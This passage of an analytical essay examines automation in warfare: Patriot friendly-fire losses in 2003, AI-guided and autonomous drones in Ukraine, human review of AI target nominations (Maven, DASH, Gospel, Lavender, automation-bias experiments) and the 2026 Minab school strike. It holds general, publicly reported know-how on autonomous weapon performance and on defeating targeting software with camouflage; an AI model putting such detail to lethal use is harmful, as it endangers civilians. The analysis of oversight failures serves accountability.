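Ten days later, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all believed an Iraqi missile was coming. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor's radar, searching for the nonexistent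 missile, found a Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The official summary differs slightly from Hawley's account. In the passages quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that its staff meant to fire. The summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. If Hawley is right, the safeguard added after the first accident helped cause the second, because one order now had two effects and the person giving it had only one in mind. Three groups had agreed about the missile, but their agreement was weak evidence if they all relied on radars suffering the same interference.

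### What the inquiries recommended and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, considered the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, over 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

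The base rate explains how such a reliable system could do so badly. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one error per 20,000 flights. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, and two of those, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. Testers who measured errors per flight would have passed the system, though a pilot would care more about the error rate per engagement.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers' skill at following everything else in the air had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, called the Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second case. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had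 done what the Army taught them.

In the quickest and most drastic change, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to give that approval, so the rule effectively removed the Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the batteries would have needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions remained in force.

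Other changes took longer. The Defense Science Board wanted a repaired IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software, displays and training that gave operators more control. British commanders ordered an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army rewrote the Patriot's software, added people to check engagement decisions, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications.

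These changes helped less than the Army had hoped. In a 2006 test of the new software and a new coordination centre, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them all too often. Eleven years later he reported that such mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. *Machine Failing* adds that by the time crews try out a new military system, it is usually too late and too expensive to redesign it. Hawley remembered an early Patriot control panel that the Army fielded even though an insect landing on it could change the settings.

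### Guiding a drone over the last stretch

In Ukraine, the main problem is keeping control of a weapon while the enemy jams its radio. The pilot of a small, explosive-carrying first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching video from its camera, which jamming can cut just before impact. With last-stretch guidance, the pilot finds a target and locks the drone onto it, and software then tracks the target's image and steers the drone over the final several hundred metres. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says such drones can complete an attack even under heavy jamming.

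This is a narrow form of autonomy. The pilot has chosen a particular vehicle, so the drone does not select a target as an autonomous weapon does. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which leaves little time for a bus to arrive.

The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a CSIS report that puts the hit rate of FPV drones at 10 to 20 percent without this guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. One or two drones with the guidance can do the work of eight or nine without it, which is consistent with those rates, since a unit without it needs five to ten drones per hit on average. The module can cost as little as $50. But the figures come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled comparison, and pilots may save drones with the module for easier targets or send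 them where jamming is worst.

A hit rate also does not show whether the pilot chose the right target. If pilots pick the wrong vehicle 5 percent of the time, raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent means that 100 drones will hit about 3.75 wrong vehicles instead of 0.75. Correct hits also rise fivefold, so the share of wrong hits stays the same. If the unit launches only 20 drones at the higher rate, it hits as many right and wrong vehicles as before, and fewer stray drones explode somewhere else.

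Developers are trying to make software recognise targets from farther away. According to the CSIS figures, the distance has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in ideal conditions. Developers also design the models to detect camouflage and decoys that fool people, but this is a goal rather than a measured result. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. Camouflage unlike those examples can therefore defeat it.

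When a drone with only last-stretch guidance loses its target, the drone is usually wasted, but when a weapon that searches by itself misses a target, civilians may be in more danger. If it fails to recognise a truck under netting, it keeps searching and passes more vehicles, each of which it might mistake for a truck. The enemy's camouflage can therefore prolong the search even if nobody changes the drone's settings.

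### Wider autonomy in 2026

The CSIS report found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Reports published in 2026 have superseded that finding.

Ukraine's Hornet drone can find its own targets as well as finish an attack that a pilot has begun. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away. Software then directs them onto the military targets they find. The makers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. This helps it recognise a Russian fuel truck, but the makers would also need many images of civilian tankers to train it to tell the two apart.

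Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes, as unconfirmed, a claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a 2024 test near the town of Chasiv Yar. People are much harder to define as a target type than vehicles, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target but may look on camera much like one who is still fighting.

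The best-documented case is a Russian Molniya drone that killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Operators launched the drone towards the petrol station, and software on board chose the final aim point. Investigators could read the list of objects the drone was trained to attack because the module was not encrypted. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone had no remote-control antennas, another sign that it flew by itself. Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war, though Nvidia confirmed that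 the photographed computers were its products.

The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its aim point, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Its targeting limits were fairly narrow, covering one site and objects such as propane tanks, but the deaths resulted from an error in flight rather than a mistaken identification. Narrow limits also can't make the choice of target lawful, because a propane tank looks the same whether or not it supplies an army. The city's defenders have since propped plastic sheets at odd angles around such tanks to confuse the software.

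| Use | What a person chooses | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Last-stretch guidance | A particular vehicle | The path to it |
| Molniya over Zaporizhzhia | A petrol station | The object to hit there |
| Hornet | A rough area | The target, anywhere in that area |

### Whether the limits stay narrow

Missile defence and last-stretch guidance are arguably the best-bounded lethal uses of autonomy. The software acts alone for seconds, against a target that a person has already picked or one that is flying at the people who switched the weapon on. Interceptor drones fit the same description. According to a press report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026), the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall has counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on Shahed-type drones, the flying bombs that Russia sends into Ukrainian cities. Nobody is aboard a Shahed, so hitting a correctly identified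 one kills no one in the air, though falling wreckage can still hurt people. The Patriot losses show that even these weapons need criteria fitted to the particular war and a crew that can tell when the computer is wrong.

Critics object that these limits will be loosened over time, because an army that relaxes them gains an immediate advantage. Both cases support this. The Army first told Patriot crews to avoid automatic mode, then came to depend on it once Scuds made it useful. In Ukraine, jamming was first a reason to let software steer for a few hundred metres. The same argument applies at two kilometres, and more strongly at 100 miles, where keeping a radio link is hardest. Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold this year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, though most of that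 growth could be in strikes where software steers only a short distance. But Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, said in a New York Times article held by the AI Incident Database that Ukraine was trying to encourage "every stage of autonomy".

People under attack have a serious answer to this objection. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, told an industry meeting that robots might kill Ukrainians in 50 years but Russians would do it within one (Wall Street Journal, reposted in Rational Political Positions' *AI in warfare*, 2026). A country fighting an invasion can't reasonably give up a cheap device that makes its drones several times more effective, particularly when a pilot still chooses the target.

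However, a drone that needs to guide itself over the last stretch of its flight does not need to search a whole district. One Ukrainian expert interviewed by UNN said an operator should still bring the drone to the target's area before it begins to search, because an error on a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Armies can also avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control but limits the drone's range.

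Limits can also become stricter. The Air Force took over the Patriot's firing decisions after three deaths on its own side, when Iraq had few missiles left to fire and the coalition controlled the sky. An army with neither advantage would have found that decision much harder. Armies should therefore treat each loosening of the limits as a new weapon and test it again among realistic civilian traffic. In the trials that Defense Daily describes, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Such a trial can measure how often a drone misses, but the organisers would have to add civilian vehicles, such as bread vans, to measure how often it would attack them.

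## Human approval at high speed

When a drone searches for targets by itself, nobody can catch its mistakes before it strikes. Officials who defend AI in targeting therefore usually promise that a person approves every attack, and the US military maintains, according to GZERO Media, that commanders always make the final decision. How many mistakes this approval prevents depends on three things an army could measure: how long reviewers have for each target, how many of the targets are wrong, and how many of the wrong ones reviewers notice.

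### Minutes per target

If an army keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, they have 14,400 minutes a day between them (10 × 24 × 60) to check targets.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target with one reviewer each | Minutes per reviewer with two on each target |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 57.6 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Manson reported that Maven's capacity rose from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained language models. In the Iran war, US forces later struck roughly 250 targets a day.

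The real times would be shorter, because the table assumes that reviewers never take breaks, consult a lawyer or wait for a new image. Keeping ten people at their desks day and night takes at least 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Nominations also tend to arrive in bunches. If half of the day's 1,000 arrive within four hours, each gets 4.8 minutes instead of 14.4.

A reviewer with 14 minutes might compare two dated photographs of the warehouse by the siding and read the agent's report on its contents, but with under three minutes could probably only read the software's summary and look at one picture.

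US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The Pentagon has not said how many reviewers it had, and staff had probably checked many of the targets in advance, so reviewers may have had more or less than 14.4 minutes for each. The table is a better guide for targets that staff found that day.

The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per target. Accounts differ on what those decisions include. Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) describes a team that identifies and strikes that many targets, but what appears to be the same story also ran in Army Times as *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The difference between "hit" and "probe" matters because 72 seconds may be enough to rule out an obviously civilian vehicle but is very little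 time to approve an attack on a building.

Software is also taking over the work that follows approval. Janes spoke to Palantir representatives in May 2026 about the software behind Maven. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once an operator approves a target, the system can automatically connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link. This saves time, but removing people from the later steps leaves fewer who might notice that the target is wrong.

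### Errors that pass review

A short formula gives the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve:

wrong approvals = targets × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If 5 percent of 1,000 daily nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, they approve 20 wrong targets a day. At 5,000 nominations and the same rates, they approve 100. But the reviewers have only a fifth of the time for each one. If haste cuts the share of errors they catch to 30 percent, wrong approvals rise to 175. To keep the number at 20, they would have to catch 92 percent of the errors while spending less than three minutes on each target.

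These rates are invented, and armies do not publish real ones. The formula also counts only mistaken targets, so it leaves out attacks on real ammunition stores that kill too many people in the bakery across the road.

Reviewers can also refuse correct nominations. If they refuse 10 percent of the 950 correct nominations among the 1,000, the army loses 95 real targets. Suppose their commander tells them to be stricter, and they then catch 80 percent of the errors but refuse 20 percent of the correct nominations. Wrong approvals fall from 20 to 10, but lost targets rise from 95 to 190. Some of the lost targets will be guns that keep firing at the army's soldiers.

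Automation bias leads reviewers to approve too much, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

### What people do with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people take such advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look.

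In most rounds, participants then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The instructions attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI distrust it slightly, while people who know a little trust it too much. The 16 percent estimate is the least certain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

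But someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so the curve measures how readily people change their answers when advised, not how often the advice misleads them. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds changed the time allowed and also made the aircraft harder to see, so the result can't isolate the effect of haste.

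In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same task with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and this time counted the mistakes (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 finished. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

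Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) for a comparison group from the public. Both figures include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the AI misled cadets 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The margins of error do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public).

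This is good news for armies, because it suggests that future officers are less likely than their civilian peers to trust AI too readily. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove every effect of greater skill or effort. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

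The 8.3 percent figure also can't be used in the formula above as the share of errors that reviewers miss. The cadets did ten short rounds in a survey that took about 12 minutes, not hundreds of nominations in a shift. Recognising a wing from a guide is easier than working out what is inside a warehouse. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while a reviewer in a targeting cell usually starts with the software's nomination and has no earlier answer to defend.

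Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. The trial counts give a reason to doubt this. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine of these, or 524, came with AI advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, almost all of the 524, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, although the paper describes a filter meant to exclude them. A cadet who answered "enemy", learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The automation bias figures do not have this problem, because a participant who already agrees with the AI cannot switch to its answer.

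Algorithm aversion can still lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the tested adviser and the one in training. An army would want its reviewers to behave like the cadets, which they can do only if it gives them honest, current test results.

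The experiment did not test one kind of automation bias that matters in a targeting cell: people may overlook something because the software gave no alert. If a program marks the warehouse but not the bakery, a reviewer who checks only what is on the screen will not think to ask about the bakery.

### Planners against software

People under pressure also make bad plans when they work without AI, and supporters of AI can point to evidence of this. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Military staff and software produced options for the same problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets.

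Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives results for the first two trials. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by the Air Force public affairs writer Henley, gives figures for the third.

| Trial | People working without AI | Software | Quality of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No time published | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people, according to the Air Force |
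| DASH 2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Disputed |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48 percent of people's options viable; 97 percent for the best software |

Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how well the software performed. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes its accuracy as "on par with human performance", but a general on the project told reporters that some of its options would not have worked. Both accounts can be right if the staff's own options also had flaws. The general called the software's errors subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather. Reviewers need more time and expertise to catch errors like that than to catch absurd ones.

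The number of options also adds to the reviewer's work. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. Software can rank the solutions and show only the best five, but the reviewer then relies on the ranking.

The 97 percent in DASH 3 is the strongest result for the software, but it has several qualifications, which project director Colonel John Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. The staff had about 20 pages of new material to remember, and the company behind the best software had reformatted all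 of it beforehand for its program to use. The Air Force published only the best program's score, so nobody outside knows how the others did. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations, and that producing options is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

Even so, more than half of the options from trained people did not work. Commanders in a war may not have the careful, unhurried officer that critics often compare AI with. An officer who can't produce a workable plan in 19 minutes may also struggle to spot the flaw in someone else's plan.

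The staff could use the 18 minutes saved to check the software's options. The published results do not show whether people would catch the 3 percent of options that were bad, which is what a commander most needs to know before relying on human approval. DASH 2 began after someone had identified the target as a warehouse, so it tested only the choice of weapon and could not show whether that identification was correct.

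### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of people approving large numbers of targets with help from software. The evidence comes from anonymous accounts that the Israeli military disputes.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that it associates with an enemy, and recommends targets. An analyst decides whether to pass each one on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the targeting division that uses the system produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, and that the air force attacked half of them. Before that, he said, analysts found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. By mid-December 2023 the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in the new war, up to 250 a day. It was unclear how many of those targets the Gospel had recommended.

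A weakness in the Gospel's data may have made false alarms more likely. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, reported after the 2021 war that the system had data on targets but lacked data on places that analysts had examined and rejected, because they had thrown that intelligence away. A program trained mostly on real depots has few examples from which to learn how a grain store differs. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

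Lavender, an Israeli military system, lists people instead of buildings. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the accounts with The Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender at one point listed 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military checked a sample, found the list about 90 percent accurate, and approved it for wide use in recommending targets. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

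If these numbers are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. Ten reviewers could get through the whole list in less than 21 hours at 20 seconds a name, but they would need 37 days at 14.4 minutes a name. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake, because not everyone on the list was necessarily attacked, and the published accounts do not explain how the military chose its sample or what it counted as an error.

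Even when the man named was a fighter, an attack on him could still have been unlawful. Officers also said that the military preferred to strike low-ranking men at home, and two officers said it usually did so with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house. A reviewer would have had to check both whether the man was a fighter and who else was in the house, and 20 seconds is hardly enough time to check either.

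The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" in question is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

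The officers' anonymity is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from judging how typical their experience was. Only one of them gave the 20-second figure in the published quotations, and he was describing one stage of the work. The military's answer is also incomplete because it describes what the rules require but not how long analysts spent. An analyst with dozens of names to clear can finish a required independent examination in 20 seconds. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle most of the dispute.

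The accounts also suggest that automation bias may be the wrong explanation. One officer defended using Lavender by saying that nobody has time in wartime to investigate every junior militant, so one accepts the software's margin of error. If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and went ahead, they chose to tolerate that error rate, and better training for the analysts would not have changed their decision.

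The American artillery targeter who went from scepticism to clicking "accept, accept, accept" is a better example of automation bias. He is one unnamed man, and his clicking "accept" doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong. But a lieutenant who took part in DASH 3 also started out doubtful, and told Henley that her trust grew even though some of the software's outputs were only "about 80% solutions".

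### Ways to make approval work better

An army can have reviewers study the photographs and reports and write down what they think the building is before they see the software's recommendation. If the two answers differ, the target goes to someone with more time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Romeo and Conti (2025) concluded that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the software's answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so adding a paragraph of the model's reasoning may do harm. Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, but neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show how much the order helps. Reviewing in this order also takes longer, since the reviewer has to study the evidence every time.

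Planting known errors among the nominations would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes and keep them alert. The evidence for the second effect is indirect. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whom Kahn and colleagues quote, found in a review of earlier research that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was constantly very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People who never see the program fail stop expecting it to, and planted errors would remind them that it can, without making the program worse. None of these experiments tested whether this works in a targeting cell.

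The measurement needs many planted errors to be precise. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true rate could be from about 36 to 81 percent. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. A cell that handles 1,000 targets a day could plant 20 errors a day, or 2 percent of its work, and have 100 results in five days. But somebody has to remove every planted target before it reaches a weapon. If software automatically sends approved targets to a weapon, the army should plant errors only in exercises or on a system that can't fire.

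A cap on tempo limits the number of targets to what reviewers can properly check in the time available. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers on duty at all times can handle 480 targets a day. The commander can add reviewers or put the most important targets first, but can't shorten the check. Horowitz and Kahn say that earlier research links time pressure to automation bias, which supports having a cap. Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares reviewers' errors at different speeds, such as three minutes and 30 minutes per target, so any specific minimum review time is a guess. Such a trial would be cheap, since it needs only old target files and some analysts.

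The cap is also the remedy commanders have most reason to resist, because it gives up some of the speed they bought the software for. Defense One (2026) warns that the Pentagon's push to deploy AI faster could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate data. Bateman told Manson in an interview that he thinks this has already happened in Gaza, with AI letting Israel strike more targets than its military could responsibly process.

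Adding a second reviewer for each target may help little unless the army also adds staff. If each reviewer independently misses 40 percent of the errors, both miss only 16 percent, and wrong approvals fall from 20 a day to eight. But if the army has only ten reviewers, each now has 7.2 minutes per target instead of 14.4. If that lowers the share each one catches from 60 to 40 percent, together they miss 36 percent and approve 18 wrong targets a day, only two fewer than with one reviewer per target. To get the full benefit, the army has to double the staff. It will also lose more good targets, because either reviewer can refuse one.

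The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their minds most often when the advice came from a thoroughly trained and tested human analyst, slightly more often than when it came from an equally well-tested AI. A junior officer who sees a respected colleague's approval may defer to it in the same way. Manson mentions that users can also ask an AI to check its answer before showing it. This may catch some mistakes, but the same model using the same data is a poor substitute for another person.

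Training is the remedy armies prefer, and the West Point results give it some support. In the nine-country results, however, people who knew a little about AI followed its advice more often than people who knew nothing, so a two-hour course that introduces the software and praises its record could make reviewers worse. A better course would have them work through cases where the program was wrong until they can say what kind of mistake it tends to make.

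All of these measures work only if the reviewer's evidence shows whether the strike should be approved. If every photograph in the file was taken before the army moved its shells out of the warehouse, two well-trained reviewers with an hour each will probably both approve the strike. A longer review helps only if someone uses the time to check the photographs' dates and send a drone to take new ones.

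## When the target data are wrong: the Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. US records listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, but it had been a school for about ten years. Several groups reviewed the target before the strike, but they all seem to have relied on the old description.

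The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation drawing on interviews with officials involved in the inquiry. CNN published separate reports in July on how commanders approved the targets.

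### From naval compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school had also been online for years. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The school was not a lawful target, although the base next door still was.

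The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Pentagon's main target database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. The database still labeled the building as military. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a different system, not connected to the target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

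Accounts differ on the age of the images used for targeting. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that they were seven years old, while CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old. The age matters because images from 2019 would already have shown the wall and the painted playground, so if planners had them, somebody misread them or never looked at them. Images from before 2016 might have shown only a naval compound, so even a careful analyst would have needed newer ones to see the mistake.

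### The days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target for Central Command, which ran the campaign. Talks with Iran had broken down shortly before, so staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets, according to The New Indian Express. They entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

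Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists, though not the whole review, from hours to several minutes. That work includes assessing how proposed targets fit the operation's aims. Former military leaders told Albergotti that people would normally review the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a rush to finalise targets, so staff do not seem to have used the saved time to check old records.

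US doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder said it was unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

CNN's reports suggest that some officers knew the records were old. The software for developing targets contained warnings that information on some sites needed rechecking. According to Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026), analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and did not get through the rest. A senior officer had to approve adding a flagged site to the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of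 the same reporting. Two of CNN's three sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

Updating mobile targets first makes sense if the aim is to hit them, because a missile launcher can move within an hour and a naval base can't. But a building's use can change even though its location doesn't. An officer who knows that a file on a naval base is ten years old may reasonably assume that the base is still there, which may also explain how officers could see a warning about the record's age and still be sure of the target. Investigators found high confidence in the military label at every stage, according to The New Indian Express.

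### The review that did not happen

Civilian harm mitigation staff, who map civilian presence around targets, might have questioned that assumption. The Biden administration had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. According to ProPublica figures reported by Straight Arrow News, about 200 people had done this work before the cuts, which eliminated around 90 percent of it. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts.

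No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Even a full team would not have helped if nobody had shown it the targets. The rules did not require a review by the team, but it had become routine.

Whether the team would have found the school is also uncertain. One person working for 48 hours without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten people would have had about 29 minutes per target, enough to look at a recent satellite image and search a public map. They could also have skipped isolated missile sites and spent longer on buildings in towns.

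### The strike and the death toll

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the provincial governor said the strike occurred at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Satellite images taken 15 minutes before the reported strike time show no damage to the school.

Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the US Navy fires from ships, hit the building and its grounds. Just Security counts three missiles and reports that the principal moved the pupils into a prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the impacts or whether the missiles followed a fixed plan, but nobody has answered publicly.

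The published death tolls also differ.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |

DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the prosecutor's breakdown of the 156 dead: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, gives the same numbers of children and teachers. The two counts may not be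 independent, since both could come from the same official list. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified victims by name from dozens of sources and grouped them into families. Its similar total is therefore better evidence than another report repeating the figure of 156. Airwars also counts at least 95 wounded.

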